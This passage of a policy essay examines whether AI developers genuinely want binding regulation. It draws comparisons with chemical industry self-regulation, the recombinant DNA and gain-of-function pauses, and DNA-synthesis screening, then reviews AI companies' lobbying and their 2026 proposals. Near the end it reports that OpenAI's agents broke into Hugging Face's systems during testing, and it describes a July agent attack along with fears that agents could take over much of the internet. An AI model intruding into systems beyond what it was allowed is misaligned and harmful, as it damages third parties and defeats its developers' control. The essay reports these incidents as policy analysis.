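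The Forum's members seem to keep their promises better than other AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed a set of promises drawn up in 2023. The researchers split the promises into small parts, keeping the original wording, and gave a company one point for each part that public documents showed it had fulfilled. All six Forum members scored at least 66 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

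As with Responsible Care, this doesn't show that membership caused the difference. The Forum's members are among the richest and most closely watched companies in the field, so they probably would have published more about safety anyway. The scores also depend on disclosure, so a company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose this gets no points. A company that publishes a little safety research may also get full credit for a promise to "advance" such research.

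At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises that went further. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would need to back it with formal regulation (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

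Many companies missed the deadline. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Some caught up later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, counts 20 signatories and 12 published policies. It is discouraging that the other eight companies had not published one, because publishing a document takes the least effort of anything they promised and is the easiest part for outsiders to check.

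The published frameworks vary a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 on 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted the best practices already in use at its competitors would score 54 percent, so most could do much better without inventing new ones.

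These scores measure only what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues found many of the promises too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The chemical industry's pollution code was also vague, since any reduction would satisfy it. But King and Lenox could look up what every chemical plant had released, whereas no comparable public register shows how often each AI developer's models behave dangerously or how close its tests have come to an accident.

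### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises of any developer in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It committed to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors were doing. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, about two months after Anthropic's framework had come first in Stelling and colleagues' ranking. Under that version, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. It promises instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

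Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace of AI development, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous, that a single company could not easily meet the old policy's strictest security requirements, and that governments had made less progress on AI safety than it had hoped.

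The first reason goes further than the free-riding argument. In the five-firm example, a firm that takes precautions alone loses money but still makes the industry safer. Anthropic claims that restraint by one company could make the world more dangerous, because customers and researchers would move to less careful companies. That may be true in a fast race, but every developer in the race can make the same argument, including the least careful one. If each company will pause only when it is well ahead, the companies behind have no obligation to stop, and the leader can avoid pausing by doubting that its lead is large enough.

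A company might have made this change because it wanted restraint but could not sustain it alone, or simply because it found its promise too expensive. A company with the first motive ought to support a law that binds its competitors too. The new reports may give outsiders more to examine than the old promise did, but the record of Responsible Care suggests that openness can calm the public without improving safety.

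Anthropic wrote its own policy, so it could change it without leaving an association or paying a fine. The Seoul promise, as Freshfields summarises it, has no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. But each signatory decides which risks are intolerable, and no court or regulator is responsible for judging whether a company has broken the promise.

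## Who asked for binding rules in biology

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause partly because less careful developers might carry on without it. Biologists paused some of their research in 1974, and as far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. No accident had happened and no law required them to stop, but that July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. The first kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would have put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria.

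### Asilomar and the campaign against a statute

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Berg warned the meeting that if its recommendations looked self-serving, outsiders would impose standards instead. On the last evening, the lawyers explained that a laboratory could face a ruinous lawsuit if its bacteria infected someone.

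The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants, and few university laboratories could do without federal money. The guidelines still fell short of a binding standard, because companies and privately funded laboratories could ignore them without penalty.

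Outsiders soon tried to impose standards anyway. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted to halt the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the halt. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have put a national commission with a majority of non-scientists in charge. The American Society for Microbiology organised resistance, and more than a hundred scientists at a conference that summer signed a letter warning Congress that heavy regulation would hold back research. They also had new evidence from a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments could not become the cause of an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September, and none of the others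 passed.

Fear of shared restrictions motivated both the pause and the campaign, but it led these scientists away from a statute. A binding standard helps careful firms by making careless ones take precautions. But NIH could already require precautions at most of the laboratories whose accidents could have hurt the rest, and scientists dominated its advisory committee. A statute would mainly have extended the rules to companies, which said they were following the guidelines voluntarily. It would also have let people whom researchers trusted less write the rules. Some scientists would have accepted a light federal law as long as it overrode stricter local ones.

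Asilomar is weaker evidence for self-government than its reputation suggests, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the pause was a mistake. Researchers also gave up only a few months of work, on experiments that hardly anyone could yet do, so nobody knows whether they would have held back for ten years with careers and patents at stake.

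### Other people's accidents

Research on dangerous viruses further strained scientists' self-government. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Biologists use the term gain-of-function research for work that gives a pathogen new abilities. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

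The accidents that led to a government pause happened in the summer of 2014 and did not involve these experiments. Nobody fell ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. A worker then found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. After that, the CDC admitted that its flu laboratory had contaminated a harmless sample with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory.

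That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017. It is one of the clearest cases of an industry-wide restriction, since most of the laboratories it stopped had no part in the accidents. The accidents helped cause the pause, but critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had been campaigning against these experiments since the ferret studies. The accidents strengthened their case, because they could point to the CDC's mishandling of anthrax as a reason not to trust a university with a flu virus that spread more easily than the natural one.

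The pause also covered work that few people had worried about. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina was adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines on them. The pause applied to his work because the adapted virus would make a mammal sicker. NIH paused 21 projects in all and eventually exempted ten, beginning with the mouse studies. The 21 projects were a tiny share of the tens of thousands of grants NIH pays for, but the pause was a severe loss for the laboratories concerned.

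Researchers who did this work argued that existing precautions were good enough and asked for narrower definitions. Their critics wanted the government to weigh the risk of each experiment before paying for it. A statute was neither side's main demand, although only a statute could have covered privately funded laboratories. The government replaced the pause with a case-by-case review that, like the pause, covered only research it funded.

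The next restrictions followed a possible laboratory accident. Some people believe a laboratory altered the virus behind the Covid-19 pandemic, while others think the evidence points to animals. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered NIH and other agencies to stop paying for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to pause or review projects that might qualify. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects stopped that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and some of the others studied antibodies.

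The policy carrying out the order came in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the policy no longer relies on a list of particular pathogens. Federal agencies may not fund work meant to produce certain results in any biological agent, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, if the work could do significant harm to society. An independent panel must review borderline projects. Universities must check all their life science research, including some that the government doesn't fund, and can lose federal money for up to five years if they break the rules. The 40 projects remain paused, and the government has said it will ask Congress for a law to cover private research.

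In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomed the ban and the provision for reviewing cases that no list could foresee. Lipsitch also wanted tighter control, but told reporters that the policy could be both too lax and too strict because it was unclear how officials would apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy would frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether.

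Both episodes support the claim that an accident at one laboratory, or even a suspected one, can stop work at others. They give much less support to the idea that this makes people ask for binding rules, because laboratories mostly responded by trying to narrow the restrictions. That was sensible if they believed, as many did, that officials couldn't tell dangerous experiments from useful ones.

### How DNA makers screen their orders

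Companies that make DNA to order have asked for a law. A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Somebody who wanted to build a virus could order its DNA the same way, because journals have published the sequences of many dangerous viruses.

To prevent this, a supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is, where they work and what they want the sequence for before deciding whether to fill the order. A customer can evade these checks by splitting a dangerous gene into short pieces and ordering them from several companies, or by using AI to design a sequence that works like a known toxin but doesn't resemble it. In an experiment that a group at MIT ran with the FBI's knowledge, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza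 virus. Getting every company to screen orders would therefore not be enough unless the screening also improved.

In 2006 journalists at *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the incident may have pushed governments and companies towards screening. Several DNA suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009, and its members follow a common screening protocol. The US government also published guidance. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) notes that this guidance differed from the IGSC protocol and that both were voluntary.

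Some companies stayed out. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for compulsory screening, says that several American suppliers will send fragments of the most tightly controlled viruses to home addresses without asking questions. On a panel organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), experts including James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience said that some companies screen rigorously, others partially and a few not at all.

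Screening DNA orders costs little compared with the damage it might prevent. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Two of its three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Any such figure also depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. The public gets almost all of the benefit, while the supplier pays the cost. Software can check most orders automatically, and free programs exist, but a flagged order needs a specialist's time. As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of that time makes up a growing share of the price.

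Suppose a supplier earns $10 on a $100 order before screening, and screening costs an average of $4 an order. A company that screens keeps $6, while a competitor that doesn't can cut its price by $3, win the customer and still keep $7. The competitor can also deliver sooner, and it never has to turn away a customer whose explanation seems suspicious.

### Lost orders and shared blame

Jason Gammack, the chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing revenue, and that "providers that skip screening may win the order". He asks for a single federal standard with audits and real penalties. Emily Leproust, the head of Twist, says that most suppliers behave well but "there are some companies that are not good actors". According to Americans for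 Responsible Innovation, the IGSC has also long called for rules that would make competition fairer.

This argument is about cost, and it would hold even if an accident at one supplier did no harm to the others. It doesn't explain why a careful company screens at all. Conscience may be part of the reason, and so may fear of being the supplier whose product killed people.

Gammack comes closer to the shared-accident argument when he writes that voluntary cooperation fails if "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work". He may mean that a disaster would discredit the whole industry, or that screening by careful companies achieves nothing if a terrorist can buy from a careless one. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* makes the second point. This gives the public a strong reason to want a law that covers every supplier, whether or not suppliers would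 suffer from each other's failures.

Campaigners have argued more plainly than manufacturers that one firm's accident could hurt the whole industry. In 2026 Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsored AB 1864, a California bill to make screening compulsory. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), they argued that the bill would level the playing field and "protect industry against incidents that could jeopardize public trust and result in backlash". The committee's list of supporters that June included Anthropic and the state's medical association, but no company that makes DNA. Campaigners have a reason to tell legislators that a bill is good for business, so their letter is poor evidence of what worries the manufacturers.

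Manufacturers were more visible in the campaign for a federal law. Leproust, Gammack and Diggans, who chairs the IGSC's board, signed a June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The letter's argument, as reproduced in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, is mainly about public danger, since a bad actor could do outsized harm through an online order. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the other signatories, and OpenAI later endorsed AB 1864. As ChinaTalk notes, the burden of screening falls on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, who would benefit if it stopped somebody from misusing their models.

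Suppliers who already screen stand to gain customers from a law requiring it, so a sceptic could say they want one in order to burden suppliers who don't. An earlier California bill, AB 70, gave better grounds for suspicion. It would have required every supplier either to join the IGSC or to satisfy the state that its screening was at least as good, so a group of established companies would have set the minimum standard for everyone else. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2021, objecting to its funding and to a patchwork of state and federal rules.

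*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) still counts regulatory capture among the risks of compulsory screening. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards would prevent it, and the free software supports their case by lowering the cost for a new company. It also helps their case that Gammack runs a young, growing manufacturer rather than one of the largest. But a specialist still has to review suspicious orders, and a small supplier may find it harder to keep one on staff. A stronger sign of good faith is that manufacturers have asked for outside audits, which could expose their own lapses too.

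None of this measures how much DNA makers would lose from a competitor's accident. No attack or outbreak has been publicly traced to a mail-order gene, so there are no resulting drops in share prices or pauses in funding to study. A disaster might send customers to suppliers with better screening, much as Waymo benefited when California suspended Cruise. It might equally lead governments to halt sales of long DNA sequences until they had inspected every company.

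### Federal policy and the bills in Congress

American policy on DNA screening has changed with each president. The Biden administration wrote a screening framework in 2024 for suppliers whose customers had federal grants. Trump's May 2025 order called for a replacement within months. The replacement was released on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

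Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. To be certified, a supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New synthesizers must not run any job that approved software hasn't cleared. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

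The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A researcher who uses an uncertified supplier can lose funding at once and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. A supplier that won't comply therefore loses its federally funded customers. This is a little like Kunreuther and Heal's proposal that airlines refuse bags from any carrier that doesn't screen them.

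Suppliers that don't screen can still sell to private laboratories, companies and individuals. The NIH guidelines left the same gap in 1976. NTI says that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. It also reports that major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, so they evidently don't think the new policy goes far enough.

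Scientists quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, but with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that somebody could still buy fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from several companies and join them. Gronvall noted that the rules for synthesizers apply only to new machines, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse.

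Two bipartisan bills could cover every American supplier. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make screening compulsory (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. A statute would also be harder to reverse than an administration's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that sudden policy changes between administrations could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening.

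### California, Britain and the European Union

California acted first when Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026, after the state assembly approved the final version 77–0. The text published in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) applies to any supplier that makes DNA in California or sells it to a customer there, regardless of who pays for the research. It requires them to follow the 2024 federal framework and publish a statement that they do. The attorney general can sue violators for up to $5,000 a day, five times the maximum in the version the Senate committee considered in June.

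That comes to at most about $1.8 million a year, which is probably more than a small supplier would save by not screening. But the amount matters only if the state catches offenders, and the law relies on suppliers' own statements and sets up no inspections. A company could also avoid the law by leaving California and refusing orders from the state, though it would lose one of the world's largest biotechnology markets.

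The way California's law refers to federal rules supports the manufacturers' preference for a federal standard. To stop later administrations from weakening the rules, the law keeps referring to the 2024 framework unless the legislature votes to change it. Five weeks after Newsom signed it, the federal government replaced that framework. Parts of the old framework were already causing difficulty. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote in October that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on an official list, and that the promised guidance had not appeared. California has delayed such provisions until October 2027, the month the new federal policy takes full effect. A supplier with some customers covered by the state law and others by the federal policy may then have to meet two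 different standards.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require checks on orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the Act before it becomes law.

Hopkins expects American rules to spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will have to screen if they want to sell in the United States. This is plausible for companies that depend on American customers. But about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, and those that sell mostly at home have no such reason to comply.

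## What AI companies asked for and what they did

The DNA makers that asked for a screening law already screened their own orders. AI companies' positions are harder to interpret, because several have called for regulation in general and then opposed particular bills.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards and could take away the licence of a company that broke them. Independent experts would audit the models.

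Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. In March 2025 OpenAI had also asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for their voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

Competition explains the change better than fear of accidents, which should have grown as models became much more capable. In 2023 OpenAI's main rivals were American, and a US licensing requirement would have bound them all. By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to OpenAI's best, and the requirement would have slowed OpenAI without affecting DeepSeek's work in China. A firm that wants rules for all its competitors may reasonably reject rules that cover only some of them. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was well ahead in 2023, when a licensing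 agency would have made it harder for others to catch up.

### Lobbying on Europe's AI Act

While Altman was asking Congress for licences, OpenAI was trying to limit its duties under the European Union's AI Act. The draft placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not itself high-risk, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on customers who put a model to such uses. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

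That autumn the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter treatment. The final Act, in force since August 2024, still binds every company that offers a general model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models.

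A company can show that it complies with the Act by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance some other way.

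### Positions on state bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, because it could hold them responsible for what others did with a model after downloading it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

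Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why he had mixed feelings. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a law could have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had the same problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort. When that happens, a company can't rewrite a law as it can its own policy.

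Later state laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

| Company | Rule | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | Argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk | September 2022 |
| OpenAI | California SB 1047 | Opposed it | August 2024 |
| Google, Meta | California SB 1047 | Opposed it | Summer 2024 |
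| Anthropic | California SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | July and August 2024 |
| xAI | California SB 1047 | Musk said the state should probably pass it | August 2024 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | EU code of practice | Signed it | Summer 2025 |
| Meta | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | July 2025 |
| OpenAI | California SB 53 | Asked the state to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead | August 2025 |
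| Anthropic | California SB 53 | Endorsed it | September 2025 |
| Anthropic | New York RAISE Act | Criticised its fines, then welcomed an amended version | June and December 2025 |
| OpenAI | New York RAISE Act | Welcomed the amended version | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Illinois SB 315 | Supported it | Early 2026 |
| OpenAI | Illinois SB 315 | Listed it among the laws it had supported | September 2026 |
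| OpenAI | California SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and AB 1864 | Endorsed them | September 2026 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote, when its support could still make a difference. The month before, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking him to let companies comply by following the EU's code or by working with a federal testing centre, though the letter did not oppose the bill by name. Lehane now includes SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, which seems to overstate its support for the bill.

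The companies became more willing to support state laws as the laws began to require things the companies already did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Their support is weak evidence of their motives because they would have to change little to comply. Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047 is better evidence because that bill would have exposed it to lawsuits.

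### Election spending

Spending on elections is more informative than a statement in favour of regulation, because a statement costs nothing. The largest effort is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group wants one national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

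Meta created its own political groups. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman and one of the group's founders, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that told the Senate in its letter that government should set the standards. In his June essay, Amodei thanks Carson and others for their comments and says Anthropic will put substantial money behind its policy proposals.

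Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, which doesn't commit OpenAI. But he was helping to pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI says it has supported. Anthropic's spending fits its public position much better. It also fits the prediction that a single firm in a small industry may find it worthwhile to pay for a campaign that would benefit others. The money went to candidates who would regulate Anthropic too, though a company that expected new rules to hurt its rivals more might have spent it the same way.

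### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each set out a plan for regulating frontier AI. Their plans differ mainly in who could stop a dangerous model.

Amodei wants AI regulation similar to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. The rules would bind any company that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency, or private testers that the government authorised and inspected, would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it, though only blocking would work for open-weight models.

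Amodei's plan is the closest to a binding standard and gives officials the most power. He would limit that power to the four dangers and add protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He may want that protection because of recent events. According to Axios, the government had stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company in that position may prefer a strict agency with published rules to officials who act without set rules.

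Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a plan in which the leading laboratories would fund a body whose board included independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would test models itself and work with government laboratories on national security. At first, companies would volunteer to submit their models at least 30 days before release, with no penalty for refusing. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model sold in the United States, and a company that refused them would lose access to that market.

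FINRA's record gives some reason for caution. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. Brokers are legally required to join FINRA, whereas Hassabis's body would begin without such a requirement.

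The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers, but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. Kahn points out that a government could also build a dangerous model for its army and never sell it in the United States, so the threat of losing the American market would not deter it.

Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and to members' markets. So the forum would check compliance but rely on its members to impose penalties. The IAEA has a similar weakness, because it can inspect a country's nuclear sites but relies on the United Nations Security Council to impose sanctions.

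Access to American models is also less valuable to a country that has good ones of its own. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, almost matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kahn. China would still lose sales abroad if it stayed outside the forum, which gives it some reason to join, but the threat would work much better on a country with no frontier developer.

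### OpenAI's request to Congress

OpenAI also wants rules inside the United States. It called for mandatory national regulation in Lehane's article of 9 September 2026 and asked Congress to act before adjourning. Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough once AI had begun to speed up AI research. He promised to support bills that OpenAI would not have written itself.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with independent assessors and auditors, SB 1119 with children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 with DNA screening. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them in the past and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. That explanation is reasonable, but OpenAI waited too long to help the bills through the legislature.

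The article also reversed OpenAI's position on state laws. In 2025 the company had wanted federal protection from them, but Lehane now encouraged states to pass similar laws that Congress could later copy. He called this "reverse federalism".

OpenAI set out its federal plan in its *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a framework that appears to be the same plan. That framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

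If this is OpenAI's plan, it would make testing compulsory but leave the final decision to the company. That is much closer to what Altman said in 2025 than to the licences he proposed in 2023. A bad test result could still help victims sue and would embarrass a company that ignored it. The Institute objects that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. CAISI's leadership was unstable that summer. Kahn reported in July that its head had resigned after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

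One of Lehane's requests is that companies notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during development or testing. This would clearly have applied to OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

### The reasons companies give

Both companies cite danger to the public first. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published three days after Lehane's article, Amodei (2026) says two things convinced him that developers must slow down. One is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other is the July attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

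Another reason is competition, similar to the one the DNA makers gave. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom", and that companies that slowed down together could do more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He had made a similar case in an essay that January, calling for some government actions that "bind everyone". Lawfare interprets him as reserving government action for market failures, such as collective action problems among laboratories.

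Companies also want to avoid different rules in every country. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined a meeting of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, where Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the companies' concern about differing rules legitimate but self-interested, because a uniform market is worth more to them.

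Neither Lehane's article nor Amodei's June essay mentions the fear that another company's accident will bring restrictions on everyone. In his September essay, Amodei says that every developer should act as if the July attack had happened to it, but he doesn't cite this fear either. His reason is that similar, less serious incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. Because he is describing a weakness the companies share, his argument would hold even if the public blamed only OpenAI.

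Lehane comes a little closer to the idea of a reputation commons. He writes that technical leadership will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. But he doesn't say that a competitor's accident could make them trust OpenAI less.

Outside observers have suggested that AI companies support binding rules because they fear being punished for each other's accidents, but the companies didn't make this argument when they called for legislation. Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its share filing, but only to warn investors, not to argue for a law. The omission doesn't disprove the explanation, because the companies may have had tactical reasons for it. A senator is more likely to respond to the threat of a biological weapon than to a threat to Anthropic's share price.

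Other observers suggest less respectable motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a theory that Amodei's September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Anthropic listed its shares two months later. But a call to slow down is unlikely to attract investors who are paying for growth, unless they take it as proof that the product is powerful.

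### A standards body without government oversight

Meanwhile, the companies have moved ahead with voluntary arrangements. In an extract in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says companies should set standards together while they wait for laws, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly.

In July the government seemed ready to take part. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body like the one Hassabis proposed, supervised by the SEC. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

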